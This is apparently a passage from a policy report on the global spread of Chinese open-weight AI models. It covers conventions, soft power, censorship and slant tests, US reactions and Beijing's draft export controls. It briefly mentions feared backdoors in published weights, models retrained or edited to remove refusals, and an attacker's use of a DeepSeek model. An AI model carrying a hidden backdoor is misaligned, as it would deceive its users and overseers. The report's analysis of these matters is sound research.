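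Some foreign observers expect much the same. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that as countries adapt a model like Kimi K3 and build tools around it, they spread reliance on Chinese standards. Khalid argues that every ministry that builds on Qwen inherits a tokenizer, evaluations and engineering habits from Hangzhou. Schaefer sees a chance for China to make other countries dependent on its AI technology, from chips to applications.

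Zhang and Xu's argument combines technical conventions and governance norms, which need separate evidence. Technical conventions can spread with a model because software has to be compatible with it. Governance norms are laws and official practices, such as China's requirement that companies register public chatbots with the authorities. A ministry can run Qwen for years without adopting any such law, and the model will still work. For these norms to spread, officials would have to learn them from China in some other way, such as through a training course or a WAICO meeting.

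### Conventions that travel with the models

The tokenizer is the best example of something that users inherit. Anyone who adapts a model must keep its tokenizer or do expensive retraining, so every derivative of Qwen normally uses Qwen's. But a team inherits that tokenizer only while it builds on Qwen. When Sunbird AI built a version of Sunflower on Gemma, it took on Google's tokenizer instead. Qwen's tokenizer is also only partly Chinese. Alibaba's engineers wrote in their first technical report, in 2023, that they had started from OpenAI's vocabulary and added Chinese words and characters.

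Much of the other technology used with Chinese models is also American in origin. Moonshot's service accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights in a file format that Hugging Face developed. Many hosts run the models with vLLM, a free program that began at the University of California, Berkeley, and that can serve two to four times as much text at a similar speed, according to Jin and colleagues. Even the permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, are American legal texts. Chinese companies had good reason to adopt all this, since it lets foreign developers try a new Chinese model without changing much else. But it also makes it easier for those developers to switch away from Chinese models.

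Khalid's point about evaluations is doubtful for the projects that have published details. AI Singapore ranked its Qwen-based model on a test of Southeast Asian languages, and Sunbird measured its models on Ugandan languages, so neither needed Alibaba to define a good answer. Teams that adapt a model to local languages have to write their own tests because those from developers in Hangzhou or California rarely cover those languages.

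Some conventions started with Chinese models. DeepSeek's API returns R1's step-by-step reasoning separately from its answer, in a field named "reasoning_content". The developers of vLLM and several other services copied the name so that software written for DeepSeek would work with them too, which made it a small de facto standard. Such a standard may have little binding force. vLLM's developers later renamed the field "reasoning" and kept the old name working for a while so that users could adjust.

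DeepSeek has had more influence through its training methods. In early 2024 it described group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. This removes the need to train a second model to estimate how good each answer should be. After R1 made the technique famous, researchers in many countries adopted it, and Hugging Face added it to its free training software. American labs that use GRPO are using a Chinese invention, which brings DeepSeek prestige. But they do not need a Chinese model, a Chinese chip or anyone's permission to use it, and because they learned it from a paper, it could have spread without the release of the weights.

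Chinese conventions for chips could bind users more tightly. A ministry that buys Huawei's Ascend servers will train its engineers in Huawei's programming tools and will prefer models that already work with them. It becomes tied to Huawei by buying the servers, whichever model it runs. Chinese models don't themselves tie a country to hardware requirements set by China, although Zweifel-Keegan suggests they do. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips, as Jin and colleagues point out, and the foreign hosts of Kimi and Qwen mostly use Nvidia too.

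Patents give a rough idea of whether commercial products have begun to follow Chinese models. Jin and colleagues searched American patents and applications for the names of language models. They often found Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies discuss the Chinese models freely in their papers. Jin and colleagues suspect that company lawyers prefer not to mention Chinese technology, so patents probably understate its use. American patents also reveal little about products in Jakarta or Nairobi. Still, they provide no evidence that later commercial products are adopting Chinese conventions.

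### Whether adopters have sided with China

The strongest evidence for Zhang and Xu's argument would be a change in how countries behave in formal bodies. Each member country has one vote on a draft ISO or IEC standard, so a researcher could compare countries where Chinese models caught on with similar countries where they did not, and see whether the first group began voting more often for Chinese proposals. A researcher could also study whose texts countries support at the ITU. Neither Zweifel-Keegan nor Schaefer cites a vote or a standard of this kind, and without such evidence the step from common use to formal adoption remains a hypothesis.

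China's main success at the UN came too early to be a result of its models. The General Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building in July 2024, half a year before R1 was released and a year before Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads. The Assembly had adopted an American resolution on AI that March. Both passed by consensus, so a country's support for either one doesn't show that it sided with China or the United States.

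Belarus, Cuba, Russia and Iran, where Microsoft found DeepSeek's chatbot popular or gaining quickly, have all signed the treaty that commits them to WAICO, a Chinese-led organisation that aligns technical standards. This overlap may not reflect the models' influence, because all four countries also have bad relations with Washington and limited access to American AI services. These conditions would push people toward DeepSeek and governments toward WAICO even if neither had any effect on the other. A better test would compare countries on good terms with both China and the United States, such as Brazil and Indonesia, to see whether those that use more Chinese models also support more Chinese proposals.

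The United States is the clearest case of a country using Chinese models without moving closer to Beijing's view of AI governance. Khalid reports that Chinese models have accounted for more than 30 percent of American customers' weekly tokens on OpenRouter since February 2026, with a peak of 46 percent. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, but they are the kind of developers whose habits might shape later products. If anything, their use of Chinese models has alarmed American officials. This shows that acceptance of the rules need not come "naturally" with the technology. But a large power with its own AI industry can resist more easily than a small country can, so the example does not rule out influence elsewhere.

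### Why open weights carry rules weakly

A company can impose its conventions more easily if it keeps its model closed. It can then change the format of requests, require customers to use its tools and cut off those who refuse. Moonshot gives up most of that power when it publishes weights. Users can retrain the model to answer differently, serve it through another company's request format and run it on any hardware with enough memory. If Moonshot later adopts a new convention, people with old copies can ignore it.

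The licence is the only rule that comes with the weights and that a court might enforce. Even the stricter licences, such as Moonshot's for K3, cover revenue and contracts rather than technical standards or governance. Khalid asks whether licences will stay permissive once users depend on the models. A company could put stricter terms on its next release, but that would give users a reason to keep the old version or change supplier.

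Language models also don't have the compatibility requirement that makes standards so powerful in telecommunications. A phone can't make a call unless it uses the same radio standard as the network. Once a country has built a network, every phone maker must follow its standard, and companies that own patents in the standard, such as Huawei, can charge royalties. But two ministries that use different language models can still exchange letters, spreadsheets and medical records, so neither has much to gain from making the other adopt Qwen.

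Other parts of China's offer would do more than its open models to keep users following the rules. A BRICS country that moved its services onto a Chinese cloud platform would depend every day on the platform's interfaces, which the operator could change. An engineer who spent a year in a Chinese training programme might choose Chinese tools for a whole career. Khalid notes that teaching is cheaper to export than chips and much harder to sanction. So far, Beijing has mostly announced these parts of the offer rather than delivered them, and it could provide both with closed models.

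AI agents may make standards more important. An agent carries out tasks for its user, and to book a flight or order medicine it may have to deal with software or agents that other companies run. Those systems need a common way to identify themselves and exchange requests. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the Shanghai conference, reports in the DigiChina forum that participants discussed whether agents from different countries would be able to work together and which standards should apply. The convention with the strongest start is the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data, which the American company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and Chinese developers also use. In July 2026, China's internet regulator issued its own, broader initiative on the global governance of agents. Beijing can promote that initiative in WAICO and at the UN even if no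 member has downloaded Kimi.

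## Whether use of the models brings goodwill, influence over opinion, or distrust

A technical standard can spread among people who dislike the country it came from, but the models give China soft power only if their users come to think better of China or to see some matters as Beijing does. The models could also damage China's image if foreigners suspect them of spying or propaganda. Researchers have tested the models' answers fairly thoroughly, and American distrust is easy to document, but almost nothing is known about whether using a Chinese model changes anyone's view of China.

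### Goodwill

No published survey or experiment appears to compare people who use Chinese AI with similar people who don't. *China's DeepSeek*, an article in the newsletter Underreported China on where the chatbot has spread, says that DeepSeek's possible influence on views of China needs closer study.

China's image has improved in general polls while its models have spread. Pew Research Center interviewed more than 42,000 people in 36 countries and reported in July 2026 that most of those countries view China more favourably than the United States. China's ratings reached record highs in Indonesia, Malaysia and Nigeria, where developers use Chinese models. But Huang, in *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the change mainly to America's decline. In Gallup's ratings for 2025, China's net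 approval was minus 1 percent and America's was a record low of minus 15. Huang also credits Chinese video games, films, toys and electric cars, each of which more people have knowingly encountered than Qwen.

The timing of changes in opinion also gives little sign that the models caused them. In a yearly survey of Southeast Asians, a bare majority said in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, that they would side with China over the United States if they had to choose. The majority picked the United States in 2025 and China again in 2026. In the United States, Pew Research Center found in March 2026 that 34 percent of Democrats viewed China favourably, up eight points in a year, compared with 18 percent of Republicans, whose views had barely changed. Party politics explains that pattern better than AI does, unless Democrats use Chinese models far more than Republicans do.

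The models have probably brought China prestige. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First, respondents in 11 countries, including Britain, France and Canada, saw China as the leading AI power (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*, Politico). But people can admire a country's engineers without liking its government, and some respondents may find a Chinese lead frightening.

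Research on foreign aid suggests that use of China's models may not bring it goodwill. *Foreign Aid and Soft Power* (Blair, Marty and Roessler, 2022) combined opinion surveys from 38 African countries with records of where aid projects were. American aid seemed to raise support for the United States, while Chinese aid did not raise support for China and may have lowered it. Free software avoids the labour disputes and debts that can turn people against a construction project, but its users may not know where it came from. A Ugandan who uses Sunflower sees a local product, and a company that builds on Qwen doesn't have to tell its customers. Any goodwill would therefore start with developers and officials, a small group who know where the weights came from.

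Online video is a closer comparison, and an experiment on it shows how a good test might work. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with more than 8,500 Americans, in which pro-China influencers on TikTok made viewers more favourable to China, while content from Chinese state media backfired. The researchers asked separately about China's economy, political system and culture, which is useful because a viewer may come to admire Chinese technology and still think the political system illegitimate. The comparison is limited because those videos were about China, while most people who use Qwen are asking for help with code or customer complaints.

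### Censorship and slant in the answers

Chinese rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and exclude content that harms the nation's image or encourages separatism. The effect is visible in the models' answers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36 percent of the time. About 22 percent of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

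The gap between Chinese and foreign models narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that censorship explains more of the gap than weaker technology does. But three of the four Chinese models dated from 2023, so the study is a poor guide to current ones.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked newer models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government between requests. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the English requests when the activity was in China and 24.0 percent when it was in a foreign democracy. Kimi offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same help for Chinese cities. The models also refused most requests to help people organise in support of the Chinese government, which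 fits Chinese censors' worry about crowds of any kind. Downloaded models may refuse less often, because one of the four tested was ByteDance's closed Doubao and the researchers counted blocks by a company's servers as refusals.

American models also refused more often when the subject was China, but the increase was much smaller. Other tests suggest that the restrictions vary widely between models and rarely matter in ordinary work. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often 19 models would help with political claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash helped with 96 percent of harmless claims and far fewer of those critical of China, but ten of the 19 models dropped by less than ten points. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) recorded only 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by eight Chinese models to answer questions about company finances. All three DeepSeek models refused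 the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi.

| Test | Request | Chinese models | Models from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | Answer questions on Chinese politics, in Chinese | DeepSeek refused about 36% | GPT-4o refused none |
| Liu and colleagues | Help with lawful political activity in China, in English | Four models refused 86.1% | Four American models refused 22.9% |
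| Liu and colleagues | The same help in a foreign democracy | Refused 24.0% | Refused none |
| *InfoOps Bench* | Help with claims critical of China | DeepSeek V4 Flash helped with 18% | Claude Opus 5 helped with 83% |
| *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* | Answer questions about company finances | Eight models refused 0.08% | Refused none |

When a model refuses to answer, the user at least knows that something is missing. A smooth answer that follows the official line may have more influence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tried to measure how often models give such answers by checking how many Communist Party talking points they agree with. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and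 very few in Spanish and Arabic. In an earlier test, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Party narratives four times as often as American models did, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

CAISI is not neutral. When it published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in NIST's press release that "American AI dominates". The low scores in English, Spanish and Arabic do little to support that message, which makes them more believable. They also matter for the Global South, where few people would ask a chatbot questions in Chinese.

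*Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, reached a harsher verdict. The study, funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, tested models from ten companies, including foreign ones that had built on Chinese weights, and found none completely free of official guidance. Qwen3 aggressively defended Chinese policy in Xinjiang when asked in English, but cited Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in Thai and Hindi. The older Qwen2.5 did roughly the reverse when asked about China's international reputation, listing criticisms in English, Malay and Vietnamese but not in Thai or Hindi. Colville and colleagues chose subjects on which they expected slant and asked each question three times, so the study shows that slant exists but not how often users meet it. Its results and CAISI's both show that the language of a question can change the answer.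 None of these figures covers Swahili or Luganda.

American models have a milder version of the problem. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov 2026, in Fortune) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (Amed and Knockel 2025) suggests a likely reason, which is that models trained on censored text tend to give answers that favor the state that censored it. Beijing therefore has some influence over how chatbots, including American ones, answer in Chinese, and it would keep that influence even if Chinese companies never released another model.

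### What survives when others adapt a model

Developers can remove much of the slant. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that retrained DeepSeek's R1 on factual answers to the questions it had avoided, without losing its reasoning ability. But most developers have no reason to do this. A team that adapts Qwen to answer questions about insurance will test it on insurance, and whatever the model has learned about Xinjiang will stay in the weights.

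Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found in *Exporting Ideologies via AI* that some models Japanese companies had retrained from Chinese ones kept Chinese political positions. Colville and colleagues questioned a model from Abeja, a Japanese company that builds on Qwen2.5 and has received a government grant. When they asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it replied in Chinese, and in one answer it said it was inclined to support the Chinese government's official position. Colville and colleagues also found that Malaysia's NurAI tended to revert to DeepSeek's training when they wrote in Chinese or made typing errors in sensitive questions.

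A model edited to stop refusing questions can still be biased. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested a version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that someone had edited to answer everything. Ko scored models on a scale from −1 (Beijing's position on Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown) to +1 (Taiwan's position). The edited Qwen discussed the crackdown freely but still affirmed, in English and in both simplified and traditional Chinese, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

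Ko also tested an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which gave a 91 percent probability to "yes" when the same statement was in the simplified characters of mainland China and 6 percent when it was in the traditional characters of Taiwan. The model may have picked up the association from the web: in a sample of 740,000 web documents, text in simplified characters used Beijing's terms for Taiwan 3.7 times as often. A four-sentence instruction at the start of the conversation moved the edited Qwen above +0.9 in every script. The slant therefore persists unless someone tries to override it, which is easy to do. Ko had to choose what counted as the correct position, and discusses at length how the wording affects the scores.

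Another way to use a Chinese model is distillation, in which developers train a second model on the first one's answers. The American company CTGT did this for financial reasoning, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and OpenAI's gpt-oss as the student. It then compared them on 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and one about somewhere else. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti 2026, Semafor) reports that DeepSeek denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the student answered that there was. CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* reports that the student behaved on such questions like the American model it started from.

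*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research that found R1's censorship did pass to models distilled from it. The two results may differ because of the training material. Lessons in option pricing probably contain little about Xinjiang, while a broad sample of R1's answers would contain more. CTGT tested only one pair of models, so its result cannot settle the matter.

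### The app and the weights

DeepSeek's app and its weights carry different risks, though public debate often treats them as one thing. Everything a person types into the app goes to a company that must obey Chinese law. A report summarised by CyberScoop found that the app sent much of its data unencrypted and had links to China Mobile, a state-owned network. DeepSeek can also change the model behind the app at any time, and its servers interrupt or overwrite answers on forbidden subjects.

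Running the weights on one's own machine, with no outside connection, avoids these problems. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, points out that the developer is still subject to China's National Intelligence Law, which lets the state demand its help. That matters to a user of downloaded weights mainly if the developer hid something in the file before publishing it. American officials worry about such backdoors, though Albergotti writes that nobody has produced solid evidence of one.

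Downloading the weights protects a user's data better than it protects the user from slanted answers. Colville and colleagues asked Kimi K2 Thinking the same questions on Hugging Face and on Moonshot's own website. The Hugging Face version, which had no internet access, followed the Chinese government's line on Xinjiang and Taiwan's democracy. The Moonshot version searched the web and gave balanced answers to some of the questions, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others it began to answer and then replaced the text with a refusal.

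Users seem to want Chinese models while distrusting China, which is close to the opposite of soft power. In *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*, Jiang reports a 2025 survey by Artificial Analysis in which 71 percent of American respondents and 87 percent of those in the EU were willing to use Chinese models. More than half of the respondents in both places would do so only on servers outside Chinese control.

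Most foreign restrictions have also targeted the app or government devices. In early 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data, South Korea suspended new downloads for about two months, and Taiwan and Australia barred government bodies from using DeepSeek's services. The Czech cybersecurity agency issued a warning that July, after which the government banned DeepSeek's products from the state administration. The warning exempted open models that users run locally with no contact with DeepSeek's servers, which indicates that the agency was more concerned about the company's access to data than about the model weights.

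### Distrust in Washington

American politicians increasingly object to the weights as well. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. Their chairmen, both Republicans, compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later budgeted $5 billion to remove it. The chairmen think the models will be a worse problem, because anyone can adapt one, rename it and pass it on inside another product.

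The committees obtained documents and briefings from three companies (Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor). They also held closed meetings with federal agencies and researchers and received classified briefings. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American infrastructure, where one assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer.

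Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees' report makes 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. The committees also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but they do not ask for a general ban.

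The report shows that well-known companies use Chinese models for routine work, but its evidence of harm is weaker. Three companies can't show how common the practice is, and the committees themselves call the cases illustrative. They warn that a model can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss. This is possible, but it leaves a company no way to show that its copy is safe. Their "early warning" is a series of break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker whose tool used a DeepSeek model. The break-ins show a real danger of publishing weights, but they have little to do with what Airbnb runs, and barring American companies from using Qwen would not have protected the banks. The comparison with Huawei also depends on models being as hard to replace as radio equipment, which small projects such as Sunflower contradict. The committees say that replacement can take months, which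 may be true of a large company that has put one model into dozens of systems.

According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the Trump administration has considered an executive order making American hosts liable for security breaches, an official advisory against using Chinese models, and the Entity List, which would bar Americans from dealing with a listed company without a licence. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the New York Times, reports that the White House prefers banning particular models to banning all of them. Congress is working on a gentler approach, described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

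Much of the American technology industry opposes restrictions. A letter of July 27 argued against regulating open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) notes that the letter avoided mentioning China. Many of the signatories profit from open models, including Microsoft and Google, which sell access to them. Other backers want to limit the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, OpenAI and Anthropic, which face cheaper Chinese competition, were reportedly lobbying in private for restrictions on Chinese models. Because both sides have commercial interests, their public statements are not a good measure of how much Americans trust the models.

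An article in Just Security proposes a compromise in which the government would test every model, American or foreign, against the same standards, including one for ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. The article predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. Ko's results suggest that Nvidia's Bolt might also fail the ideological test if the prompts were written in simplified Chinese characters.

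### Soft power or a cheap input

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and was later chief scientist at Baidu, makes the best-known case that adoption of a country's AI models gives it soft power. *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, an article by Gardels in the magazine Noema, reports that Ng compares the models to Hollywood films, which spread American ideas about liberty to people who only wanted to be entertained. Similarly, someone who asks a model about Tiananmen Square gets an answer that reflects the values of the country that made the model. Ng adds that if the world's software companies build on Chinese models, Americans will have less say in how the technology develops.

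The evidence from derivatives strengthens this argument. The slant can pass into a Japanese or Malaysian product whose users don't know it is there, so it could influence people who would never trust Chinese state media. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likewise treats wide use as a channel for both dependence and ideology, and says Chinese systems spread through open release and aggressive pricing (CNAS, 2026).

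Comparing language models to Hollywood overstates their influence, though. A film shows America to an audience that knows whose film it is, whereas a customer asking Airbnb's assistant about a refund may not know whose model is answering. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese computer scientist, told Gardels that models everywhere carry the values of their makers, and research supports this. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) reports differences in ideology among American models, as well as between regions, in how 19 models described 3,991 political figures. Users abroad therefore have no neutral model to choose, and may care little which foreign bias comes with a free one.

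Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, takes the opposing view. "These are raw materials," she told Semafor. On this view, a company uses Qwen as it would use Chinese steel, without owing China money or goodwill. This fits with the near absence of refusals in financial work, Airbnb's use of American servers, and the survey respondents who wanted Chinese models without Chinese hosts.

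So far, the cheap-input view describes business use better. Ng's argument is stronger for general chatbots, school tools and government information services, where people may ask about history or world affairs. Even there, the tests measure only the models' answers, not whether readers believed them. A person who asks about Tiananmen and gets a refusal may think less of China.

A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between the two views. Researchers could give several thousand people in Kenya or Indonesia the same assistant for a few months, telling some that it was Chinese, some that it was American and the rest nothing about its origin. If people who were told it was Chinese came to like China more, the models would be producing goodwill. If only people who had asked about politics changed their opinions, and they moved toward Beijing's positions whatever they had been told about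 the assistant, the slant in its answers would be influencing them. If opinions didn't change in any group, the result would favour Horvath.

A government's behaviour would also show an attachment that goes beyond price if it kept using Qwen after a better and equally cheap American model came out, and no Chinese chips or contracts tied it to Qwen. Sunbird, which has also built on Gemma, has shown no such attachment.

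## The limits Beijing itself has begun to place on releasing weights

Nobody has measured how much goodwill the models earn China, but the Chinese government has had to weigh open release against conflicting aims. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls that would cover the country's largest AI models. Chinese legal scholars had already been debating for some time which weights a company should be free to publish.

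### From a court roundtable to a draft rule

In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court held a roundtable at which Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed sorting open-source AI into three tiers. Cheung and Wang, who call this approach tiered governance, summarise the proposal:

- Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would only have to file with the regulator.
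- Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Developers would in principle not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

At the same meeting, Gu Lingyun of Peking University said that once people have modified a set of weights and passed it on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where it went. Yet Gu also described open weights as infrastructure that matters to China's sovereignty, because a user who holds them does not depend on a foreign supplier.

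Several other scholars favour a tiered approach to release. They include Zhang Huibin, the best-known Chinese advocate of the diplomatic use of open weights, who expects them to carry Chinese standards abroad but does not want every model released. Huang Li, whose research has state funding, would go further, with a negative list based on what models can do, regardless of their size. It would bar publication of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems.

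These were academic proposals, but MOFCOM was already talking to companies. In early July Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the talks covered restricting overseas access to those models, including unreleased ones. That would have gone well beyond a rule on publishing weights, because it would also have affected closed models such as ByteDance's Doubao, and ByteDance would have lost foreign API customers. Cheung and Wang write that officials also suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

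The ministries had begun work on the draft in the first half of the year, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an explainer from a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. Kimi K3 came out in July, so it cannot have prompted the rules, though it may have influenced the details. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng, who took part in the discussions, told the account that officials kept revising some of the AI entries as the industry developed, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' suggestions. State media have an interest in presenting the process as consultative. Still, the October draft does not restrict foreign access through APIs, so either the companies persuaded officials to drop such a restriction or officials had never settled on one.

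南风窗's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in a Guangdong magazine, argues that the failed sale of Manus to Meta also helped push Beijing toward a standing system of rules. The government had to undo that deal after the companies had agreed to it, whereas with a published list of controlled technologies, companies can see in advance what they may not sell.

### What the draft would restrict

Announcement No. 48 (2026) from China's Ministry of Commerce would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Companies could not export the 14 prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export the 26 restricted ones.

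The annex to the announcement sets the thresholds. As 南风窗 reports them, the core technology of a large model becomes restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

- training it took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The test based on the number of weights is the easiest to apply, because developers usually announce that number. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is above the threshold. 南风窗 also places Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 above it, and 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* puts Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is below the threshold, but 南风窗 judges that it qualifies by rank.

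The computing test may cover fewer Chinese models than the size test. Engineers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per active weight per token of training text. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built from K3, uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so its main stage of training would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than four times what Alibaba used for Qwen 3. Later training would add to the total, but K3 could well be under the computing threshold while far above the one for size. An American company with more chips and a smaller model might exceed the computing threshold but not the one for size.

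By the same estimate, a small model is far below both thresholds. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion weights, just over 1 percent of the threshold for weights. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen 3, training used about 6 percent of the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

The ranking test is harder to apply, since 南风窗 does not mention which ranking counts. Kimi K3.1 Pro came second on one list at its launch and thirteenth on another. It is large enough to need a licence whatever its rank, but a company with a smaller model of similar quality could not be sure whether it needed one. A company could also come to need a licence without changing its model, because a rival's model dropped out of the top ten.

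Two other sets of rules, the first of which concerns training data, could apply to a model that meets none of these tests. Chinese law separates "important data", which could harm national security or the public interest if it leaked, from a more sensitive class called "core data". The draft would restrict the export of models trained on China's important data and prohibit the export of those trained on core data. Yuyuan Tantian stresses that this applies to models of any size. A small version of Qwen that a hospital has trained on such data could therefore face tighter control than Qwen itself.

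The other set covers AI agents. 南风窗 reports that an agent technology would become restricted if, at specified levels of accuracy and success, it could plan a chain of at least 20 steps, coordinate at least 60 agents working at once, or choose among at least 200 outside tools. Technology at that level made mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure would be prohibited. Kimi's strengths are coding and tool use, so Moonshot may also have to check any agent software it publishes with its weights against these thresholds.

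### How the draft treats models that companies publish

Up to this point the draft resembles Chen's scheme. Most technology stays unrestricted, frontier technology needs a licence, and the most sensitive technology stays in China. But Chen wanted a security assessment for frontier models that companies planned to publish, and the ministries chose something much lighter.

The controls do not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, including the weights of Kimi K3, the published version of Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For future releases, MOFCOM's spokesperson (2026) promised automatic licences that would let companies export almost as soon as they report. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models above 2 trillion weights would be restricted, but that later open releases could also get automatic licences.

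Companies would not need a technology export licence to sell access to their models. The spokesperson said the requirement would not cover APIs, apps, websites, online software or small models on users' own devices, even where the underlying model is restricted. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but licences would be automatic for lower-risk cases such as a Chinese company's own overseas cloud.

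| Model | Test it meets | What the draft would mean for it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Size | Outside the controls, because the weights are public |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Size | Registration before release on November 4; an automatic licence if the final rules had been in force |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Size | The published version is outside the controls |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | World ranking | Outside the controls, because the weights are public |
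| ERNIE 5.0 (closed) | Size | API access free; a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | Free, unless Alibaba trained it on important or core data |

The row for ERNIE 5.0 shows that Baidu would face a stricter licensing process for selling the model privately than for publishing its weights. To install the model on the servers of one bank in Jakarta, Baidu would have to apply for a licence, which officials could refuse. If it published the weights for everyone, including that bank, it would qualify for an automatic licence. As a security measure, this is backwards, since officials could at least identify the bank. The difference makes sense only if officials see a benefit in publication that a private sale does not bring.

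The draft also has a precedent in Washington. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. According to Cheung and Wang, the department withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Governments have a practical reason to exempt weights that are already public, because they can't recall them. That reason doesn't apply to unpublished models, so Beijing's automatic licences for future releases are a policy choice.

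Two more provisions connect the controls to diplomacy. The list of activities that qualify for automatic licences includes taking part in international standard-setting. The spokesperson also promised extra help with technology exports that WAICO members need for training, sharing technology and writing common rules. Members can download Qwen without this help, but it would matter for things that China does not give to everyone, such as a closed model installed in a ministry or the engineering behind a computing cluster. If the promise becomes a working procedure, it would give governments a practical reason to join WAICO that open weights do not provide.

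### The registration duty and what companies have done since

Most of the announcement is a proposal, but one part took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone who exports a listed technology must first register on a MOFCOM website. This requirement covers transferring ownership to a foreign party, licensing a technology for use abroad, and putting its owner under foreign control, as Manus tried to do. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice. The requirement also covers exports already under way on October 16.

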